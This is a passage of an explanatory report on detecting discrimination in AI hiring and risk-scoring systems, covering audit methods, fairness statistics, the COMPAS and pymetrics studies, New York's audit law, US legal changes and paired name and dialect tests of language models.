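# Detecting Discrimination in AI Systems from Their Outputs, Training Data and Internal Decisions

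## What a discriminatory pattern is and where an auditor can look for it

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats some people worse because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids basing certain differences in treatment. The system might rank job applicants, score borrowers or decide which patient a doctor sees first. Lenders and courts used statistical scores long before anyone called them AI, but today's systems reach more people and their decisions are harder to explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment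 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination.

An auditor is anyone who investigates how such a system treats people. The auditor could be a regulator, an academic, a firm the employer hires, or the employer itself.

### How a model comes to make decisions

A company that receives more applications than its recruiters can read might want a model that takes in a résumé and a job description and returns a yes or no on whether to interview the applicant.

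One way to build this résumé screener is to train a model on the company's own files. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) compare the data to a spreadsheet in which each row is a person the company dealt with in the past. Most columns hold what the company knew when that person applied, and at least one holds how things turned out. That outcome is the label, the answer attached to each training example that the model learns to predict. Someone has to choose which outcome to use. No column directly records whether someone is a good worker, so the company might use whether a recruiter invited the person to interview, how much the person sold in a year, or what a manager wrote in a review. A model that predicts one of these may be poor at predicting another.

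The builders also choose an objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, which here might be the number of wrong guesses about the label. A training program then searches for the combination of columns that does best on that objective. It gives a lot of weight to a certificate if employees who hold it have done much better, and none to handedness if left-handed employees have done just as well as right-handed ones. Finally, the builders test the model on past cases they kept out of the training, to check that the patterns it uses hold beyond the training data.

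Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people tend to confuse. The "trainer" turns past data into a scoring rule called the "screener", which scores each new applicant. People decide which past workers, label and columns go into the trainer, and the screener follows mechanically from those decisions.

Many current systems use a neural network for the scoring rule. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, such a network passes data through layers of connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the answer closer to the correct one. Nobody writes the rule by hand. The weights make up most of the model's parameters, which are the stored numbers set during training. Activations are the numbers the layers compute while processing a particular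 input, so each résumé produces its own.

The company may well skip all of this and use a general language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody needs to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever actually comes next. In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, and they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the sort they prefer. This last method changes the objective from matching the text to satisfying the raters.

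The company then writes an instruction such as "you are screening candidates for this job" and pastes in a résumé. Nobody trained this model on the company's hiring data. If it favours some applicants over others, the preference came from the pretraining text, the post-training or the instruction, and the company controls only the instruction.

### A gap, an influence and a wrong

*Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" based on attributes such as race or gender. This fairly describes how people use the term, but an auditor has to consider the parts of the definition separately, because evidence that outcomes differ does not show that they are unjust, or even that the attribute affected them.

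Suppose the résumé screener accepts a smaller share of the women than of the men. This is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. The screener might be the cause, or the men who applied this year might have had more experience in the trade. In an example that doesn't involve AI, African-Americans made up 15% of college-age Americans but only 6% of students at top private universities. Kleinberg and colleagues, who give the example, think the gap is more than enough to show that there are serious barriers somewhere in American life. But it doesn't show whether the barrier is in the admissions office or in the schools twelve years earlier, and a court case has to identify a particular decision by a particular defendant.

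Disparities also occur in systems that never receive the attribute. COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the dispute over COMPAS started much of the field.

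To say that an attribute influenced a decision is to claim that the decision would have been different if only that attribute had changed. For example, a applicant's gender influenced her rejection if she would have got the interview as a man with everything else the same. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for this in language models. The test uses two versions of each input, one that strengthens the signal of an attribute and one that weakens or removes it, and looks at the cases where the model's decision flips between them. If flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain, the attribute has a causal influence on the model's decisions.

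They call such a systematic shift a bias, and state explicitly that they use the word as a description, without judging whether the shift is unfair. One of the models they tested on hiring favoured applicants with stronger Spanish. That preference is sensible for a job on a bilingual helpline but harder to defend for a job where nobody speaks Spanish.

Disparity and influence can each occur without the other. The screener might not use sex at all and still pass women at a lower rate, because it favors unbroken employment and more of the women have taken time out of work. Or it might lower women's scores because of their sex in a year when the women are better qualified, and pass both groups at the same rate.

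The question "what if she had been a man?" also has two problems as a test for discrimination. Suppose the screener penalises women, and this applicant also lacks a licence that the job requires. The screener would have rejected a man with the same résumé, so the test finds nothing, although the penalty is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses this problem and a deeper one, which it credits to Hu. The auditor has to decide what "everything else the same" covers. For example, an auditor who swaps a man's name for a woman's must choose whether to also change the captaincy of the men's rugby team, or an unexplained year away from work, which recruiters may read differently for a mother and a father. That choice already requires a view of what counts as treating someone differently because of sex, which the test was supposed to settle.

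Measuring a model cannot by itself establish whether a given influence is wrongful. Under the encyclopedia's generic definition, discrimination is disadvantage because of a trait, and an act can fit that definition without being wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes the bad cases bad. Some say it is the harm. Others give the example of a sexist boss who fires a woman, who promptly finds a better-paid job and never learns why she was fired. She is no worse off overall, but most people will still feel that the boss wronged her, which suggests that the fault lies in the disrespect. This second view is harder to apply to software, because a résumé screener has no attitude towards anybody. Someone who holds it would have to find the disrespect in the people who built the screener or chose to use it.

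Lawyers use a different pair of ideas. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. It covers an employer who dislikes working with women and, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, one who rates women lower based on accurate statistics about how soon they leave.

A rule has disparate impact if it looks neutral but burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. If a security firm's running test excludes more women than men, the firm has to show a strong connection between running speed and the job.

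Burrows judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. US enforcement of the disparate-impact rule is unsettled. The Justice Department has declared the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional, but the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute itself.

Instructing the résumé screener to prefer men would plainly be disparate treatment. A rule that marks down career breaks raises the issue of disparate impact, and the outcome would depend on whether an unbroken work record has much to do with doing the job well. A neural network that infers the applicant's sex from the wording of the résumé and lowers the score on that basis, without being instructed to, is harder to classify.

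### Outputs, construction and internals

An auditor needs the least permission to examine a system's outputs. Black-box access allows an auditor only to send inputs to a system and read what comes back, such as by submitting résumés to the résumé screener and collecting its answers. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, traces the method to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws.

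One of the earliest audits of a computer system examined bias towards an airline rather than bias involving protected attributes. American Airlines had built SABRE, a booking system for travel agents, and rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled the results and found the bias without seeing any of the code. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, and American's president more or less confirmed that the system favoured American, saying the company had built it for that reason.

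An auditor can use a system's outputs to check whether groups fare differently and whether a particular applicant's result changes when the name is changed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that nobody can work out in general what a program will do by reading its code, so one has to run it. They also think software is easier to test than people, because an auditor can rerun a résumé screener with the name changed. A hiring manager spends about six seconds on a résumé, according to one eye-tracking study they cite, and can only guess afterwards how he would have treated the same person under another name.

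A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is also an output. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as something to monitor, without assuming that it records what the model computed.

Other questions are about what people did before the first application came in, such as whose résumés went into the training data, who supplied the labels, and what the company asked them to judge. To answer these, an auditor needs what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls outside-the-box access. This is information about how developers built the system and how people use it, including data, code, documentation and internal test results.

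With that information, an auditor can try to trace a disparity to its causes. Kleinberg and colleagues propose working out how much of it comes from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure, and attributing the rest to disadvantages that arose outside the decision. This works only if someone kept the records, and they would make record-keeping a legal requirement. They had in mind a fixed trainer with a stored dataset, but the records for a screener built on a general language model are split between the developer, who holds the pre-training text and the raters' judgments, and the employer, who holds the instruction. Even partial information can help. Casper and colleagues note that if the raters came from an unrepresentative group, that suggests which social biases to test for.

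White-box access gives the auditor the model's parameters and activations. The auditor can then record what each layer computes as the model processes a résumé, change those values, or train the model a little further and see how its behavior changes. These methods help the auditor study how the model gets from input to answer. For example, the auditor can investigate whether the activations encode the applicant's sex when the résumé never states it, and whether the decision depends on that information.

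Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to conservatives and liberals in different ways. The auditor can find examples by sending it questions. If the auditor also finds that a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's activations which kind of user is writing, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot will reliably not pander in this way, because the activations do not seem to contain the information it would need.

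The route also bears on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination describes a view on which it is direct if a representation of the person's trait is part of what explains the disadvantage, and indirect otherwise. In a human manager that representation is a thought, and the nearest equivalent in the network that picked up sex from the wording of a résumé would be a pattern in its activations, if such a pattern counts as a representation at all.

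Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box for access that falls between these kinds. An auditor with grey-box access might see the probability behind the screener's yes but none of the weights. How much access an audit needs is in dispute. Developers worry about leaks, but an auditor can run white-box tests through an interface that leaves the parameters on the developer's servers. White-box access does not include the construction records, so an auditor could have every parameter of the résumé screener and still not know who labelled the résumés.

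## Gaps between groups in a system's outputs

An auditor who has the résumé screener's decisions and knows each applicant's sex can start by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the screener shortlists. If the screener shortlists 180 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women, the rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, of 0.67.

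The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and the EEOC voted to drop in December 2026. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the agencies' term for a gap large enough to investigate. The screener would have had to shortlist 96 women to reach 0.8, and 120 to match the men's rate.

Some gaps are luck. If only 60 men and 40 women had applied, and the screener had shortlisted 18 and 8 of them, the ratio would still be 0.67, but two more women on the shortlist would have lifted it above 0.8. Auditors therefore also compare the gap with the variation they would expect from chance if both groups had the same underlying rate:

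z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Chance alone produces a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. With 1,000 applicants the screener's z is 3.5, which is hard to attribute to chance, but with 100 applicants it is 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

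The ratio also depends on how selective the system is. A less selective screener that passes 90% of men and 80% of women has the same ten-point gap but a ratio of 0.89. It satisfies the rule even though it rejects women twice as often as men.

### Error rates, and why they conflict

Selection rates don't account for which applicants were qualified. An auditor who has that information can also compare groups on four other measures. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the screener shortlists. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it shortlists. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.

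An auditor often doesn't know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, because the company finds out how well someone works only if it hires them.

Even with perfect information, a system usually can't be equal on all of these measures at once. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the share who are qualified (the base rate) is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The screener's true positive rate and precision are both 80% in each group.

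| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The false positive rates have to come out at 20% and 5%. Precision of 80% means one unqualified person on the shortlist for every four qualified ones, so the first group gets ten and the second gets four. The first group's ten come from only 50 unqualified applicants, and the second group's four come from 80. In general, if b is the base rate, v the precision and t the true positive rate:

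false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

If b differs between two groups, then v, t and the false positive rate can't all be equal, unless the screener makes no false positives or shortlists nobody who is qualified. The builders could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but the true positive rate would fall to 20%, so the screener would reject 40 of the 50 qualified people in that group. The selection-rate ratio in the table is 0.4, so the screener fails the four-fifths rule even though it is equally precise for both groups.

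### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict was behind the 2016 argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. A positive here is a label of medium or high risk, so a false positive harms the person who gets it.

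In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants with no new arrest. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders labelled low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, replied that a score meant much the same thing whoever received it. The data largely support this claim. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

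Both sides' figures were correct. In those data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula above while studying COMPAS, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time.

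The choice of which measure should count can't be made by mathematics alone. A judge who reads "high risk" on a form needs the label to be equally reliable for every defendant, which favours precision. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who would never have reoffended, because it is the chance that such a person is labelled high risk anyway.

Each measure has a weakness. If twenty more plainly unqualified people from the second group applied to the résumé screener and it rejected them all, that group's false positive rate would fall from 5% to 4%, even though the screener's decisions about everyone else had not changed. The screener that turned away 40 of 50 qualified people could still have equal precision across groups. And when base rates differ, almost any tool can be made to look unequal by choosing the right measure. An unequal error rate is therefore weak evidence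 of a defect until someone explains why that error matters most for the decision.

### How totals hide gaps

The choice of which decisions to count together matters as much as the choice of measure. For example, a company might use the screener for two roles. In the warehouse it passes 30 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, and in the finance department it passes 20 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.67 in each role, but it is 1 when the roles are combined, because the screener passes 50 of 200 applicants in each group.

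Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison. With 100 applicants per group, z in either role is only 1.6, so the auditor can't rule out chance. With 1,000 per group, it would be above 5.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found gaps between groups in a real hiring system that did not show in its totals. They obtained about 4 million applications that one company, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above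 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The researchers think employers very likely reject the applicants whom the models don't recommend.

The overall recommendation rates of pymetrics' models did not suggest discrimination. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was about 0.90 times the highest. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar totals and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

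Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They required a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Because hundreds of such tests will produce some positive results by chance, they also applied a correction that holds the expected share of false alarms to 5%. After this correction, 82 of 772 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47 of 883 showed it against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone through.

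Bana told a trade magazine that the mechanism is like a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). She called this "roughly the pattern we found". The published counts suggest a more lopsided pattern, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Milder gaps elsewhere seem to have diluted the severe gaps more than gaps in the other direction cancelled them.

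Combining groups can hide gaps, just as combining jobs can. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at sex alone, they found few positions with adverse impact, 17 against women and one against men. When they looked at race and sex together, they found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

The models produced these gaps even though the games do not overtly encode race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect that this made them undercount the affected positions, since many had too few applicants to test. The missing data could also distort the rates if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

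The same study found a pattern that comparing groups would not reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, the number of people rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The difference probably comes from the use of one vendor, pymetrics, which stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Some employers also shared the same model, so a rejection from one was automatically a rejection from the other.

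The researchers also asked pymetrics to run about 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But someone who applied only to plausible jobs would need to apply to about 25 to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

It is unclear how far this extends to other tools, since results from games may differ from those of résumé screening. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they could not compute the error rates described above. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps. The researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased (Stanford University, 2026).

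### New York's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor measure these gaps every year. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

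The city's guidance also allows a vendor to give an auditor data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to pool all the data without separating it by position or employer. An auditor who did this with the pymetrics data would report the reassuring totals and miss all 82 positions. The researchers recommend that regulators require a ratio for each position.

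Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

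The agency struggles to spot a breach when an employer neither discloses its use of AI nor posts an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Wright, Muenster and colleagues call a related problem "null compliance" in *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

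### What a gap proves in court

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, the plaintiff in a disparate-impact case has traditionally had to show first that a specific practice produces a significant disparity between groups. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Stanford results would support only the first step of a case against the pymetrics employers.

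On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel read the law much more narrowly, as forbidding "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, lists the changes the office proposed. Under these changes, courts would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer equally well.

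Under this reading, a gap matters mainly as evidence of intent. The reading is hard to apply to a model like those of pymetrics, whose builders were trying to prevent the gap. Selection rates alone also cannot meet the causation requirement, so a plaintiff would need other evidence, such as paired tests or records of how the builders chose the training labels.

The opinion is not a court ruling, but it binds federal agencies, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) points out. It followed a 2025 executive order that had already told agencies to give such cases low priority. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

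The EEOC went further on 8 December 2026, when it voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission also voted that day to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. Neither vote repeals Title VII, but the commission will have less data for detecting gaps between groups.

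Some states have instead tightened their rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had received more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform, many within minutes of applying. The judge ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and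 more than 15,000 have done so.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she let most of the other claims continue in June 2026. One of these claims is that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments, which show how much evidence a plaintiff needs before measuring a gap between groups. Workday contends that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants, because each customer decides whether to switch those features on. The plaintiffs'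 expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this similarity doesn't show whether the software made those outcomes more frequent for older people. Testing that would require comparing selection rates by age for each job, with the features on and off. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

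## Paired tests that change only the protected attribute

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. An auditor can use a paired test to find out whether the résumé screener's decisions depend on an applicant's race or sex. The auditor gives the screener two inputs that differ only in the signal of that attribute and compares its decisions.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes a test of human employers in which the researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. To find names that signal race, they searched Massachusetts birth records for first names much more common among babies of one race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Jerome, which was distinctively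 Black in the records but which many people did not associate with Black people. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and the researchers randomly chose one of each kind to carry a Black-sounding name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for applicants with White names but by only 0.5 points for those with Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

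An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore had to compare different résumés and rely on random assignment to make the two groups equally qualified on average. A language model that reads each résumé in a fresh session has no record of the last one, so an auditor can send it the same document under both names, thousands of times. The method requires an input in which the auditor can change only the protected attribute. It would not work on the pymetrics models, which score how people play games, because there is no name to swap.

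### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 résumés to the screener twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The screener accepts both versions of 440 résumés and rejects both versions of 470. It accepts only the man's version of 60 résumés and only the woman's version of 30. Overall, it accepts 50% of the men's versions and 47% of the women's, a gap of 3 percentage points.

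McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this gap. It ignores the 910 pairs in which both versions got the same answer. If the name made no difference, each of the other 90 pairs would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 45 of each. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

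Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 10 or more less than one time in 600. To correct for small counts, some auditors subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers favoured the White applicants for 111 advertisements and the Black applicants for 46, which gives a statistic of about 27 without the correction.

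Pairing makes a test much more sensitive. If the auditor had sent 1,000 men's résumés and 1,000 different women's résumés and got the same selection rates of 50% and 47%, the z statistic for the difference would be only 1.3, which chance could easily produce. Variation among the résumés would obscure the 3-point gap.

The test measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of flip. If 45 pairs had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero, even though 90 applicants would have got a different answer under a different name. Some of those flips may have nothing to do with the name, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. An auditor can estimate how often this happens by sending identical requests twice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale.

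### Audits that disagree

Paired tests of language models have found bias in both directions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, of which two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found that models penalised them, and two found a mixture. Results differ even between audits of the same model, GPT-3.5. In one study by Nghiem and colleagues, models preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one person at a time.

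The age of the models explains part of this. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants each, for about 6,000 real job postings. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. These are six of the 14 results, with a positive gap favouring White names:

| Model | Released | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap (points) |
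|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White names. Seven of the other 13 favoured Black names by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-oss-120b had only a small overall gap, but it gave the two names different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, so a small gap doesn't rule out different treatment of individual applicants.

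Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training reversed the direction of the bias. Their evidence for a trend over time is thin, because only one of their models predates 2024. Lukk's list offers some support, since the audits that found penalties tested GPT-3.5 and contemporaries such as Llama 2 and PaLM. But one of the two audits that found the opposite tested Claude 2.0, also from 2023, so model age can't fully explain the difference.

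The results for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM are of little use to an employer choosing a model today, because those models are outdated. Recent papers can also test old models. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026, but their five models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They wrote 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each and asked the models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by between 1% and 2.8%.

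In Keita and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini, playing a recruiter, set men's salaries $899 higher on average than women's, yet in Gao and colleagues' test it shortlisted women more often than men. The results may differ because the tasks differed or because the researchers changed different things. Keita and colleagues changed the descriptive wording as well as the name, title and pronouns, using adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they varied the wording separately from the other details on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest.

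Most of these gaps are small compared with the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, whose callback rates give a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. GPT-3.5 selected 91% of applicants, so its 2-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. The largest gap in Gao and colleagues' study was for Claude 3 Haiku, which selected about a quarter of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 points. Its ratio was about 0.8, the threshold that the four-fifths rule used to set.

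A yes-or-no test may also miss effects that appear in real use. Many employers would have a model summarise a résumé for a recruiter or a second model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million such summaries and found that names mainly affected how the summary evaluated the applicant, rather than which facts it took from the résumé. Results also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic context to it.

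### Dialect as a signal of race

Changing names is the best-known way to test for racial bias, so developers may have trained their models to handle names carefully. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested dialect, a less obvious signal of race. They matched tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. The tweets in one pair begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" and other adjectives.

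The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since the 1930s. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations.

Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

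Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had further training on human feedback. The later model described African Americans much more favourably, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. An auditor who tested only explicit mentions of race would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general penalty for unusual or careless writing did not adequately explain the results. A dialect swap is still a less controlled test than a name swap, because it changes the applicant's own writing, which matters for some jobs, and may signal class or region as well as race.

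All the models in that study, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of bias in three later models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated tweets lower for intelligence and politeness when they were written in African American English, and the difference grew when the models were given both versions at once.

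Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues got more favorable answers when they named the racial group. The results may differ because the models were trained to avoid bias when a racial group is named but not when a dialect is. Neither study used job applications. Few résumés contain dialect, so the findings matter most for systems that read chat interviews or applicants' social media.

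### Whether the form of the question changes the answer

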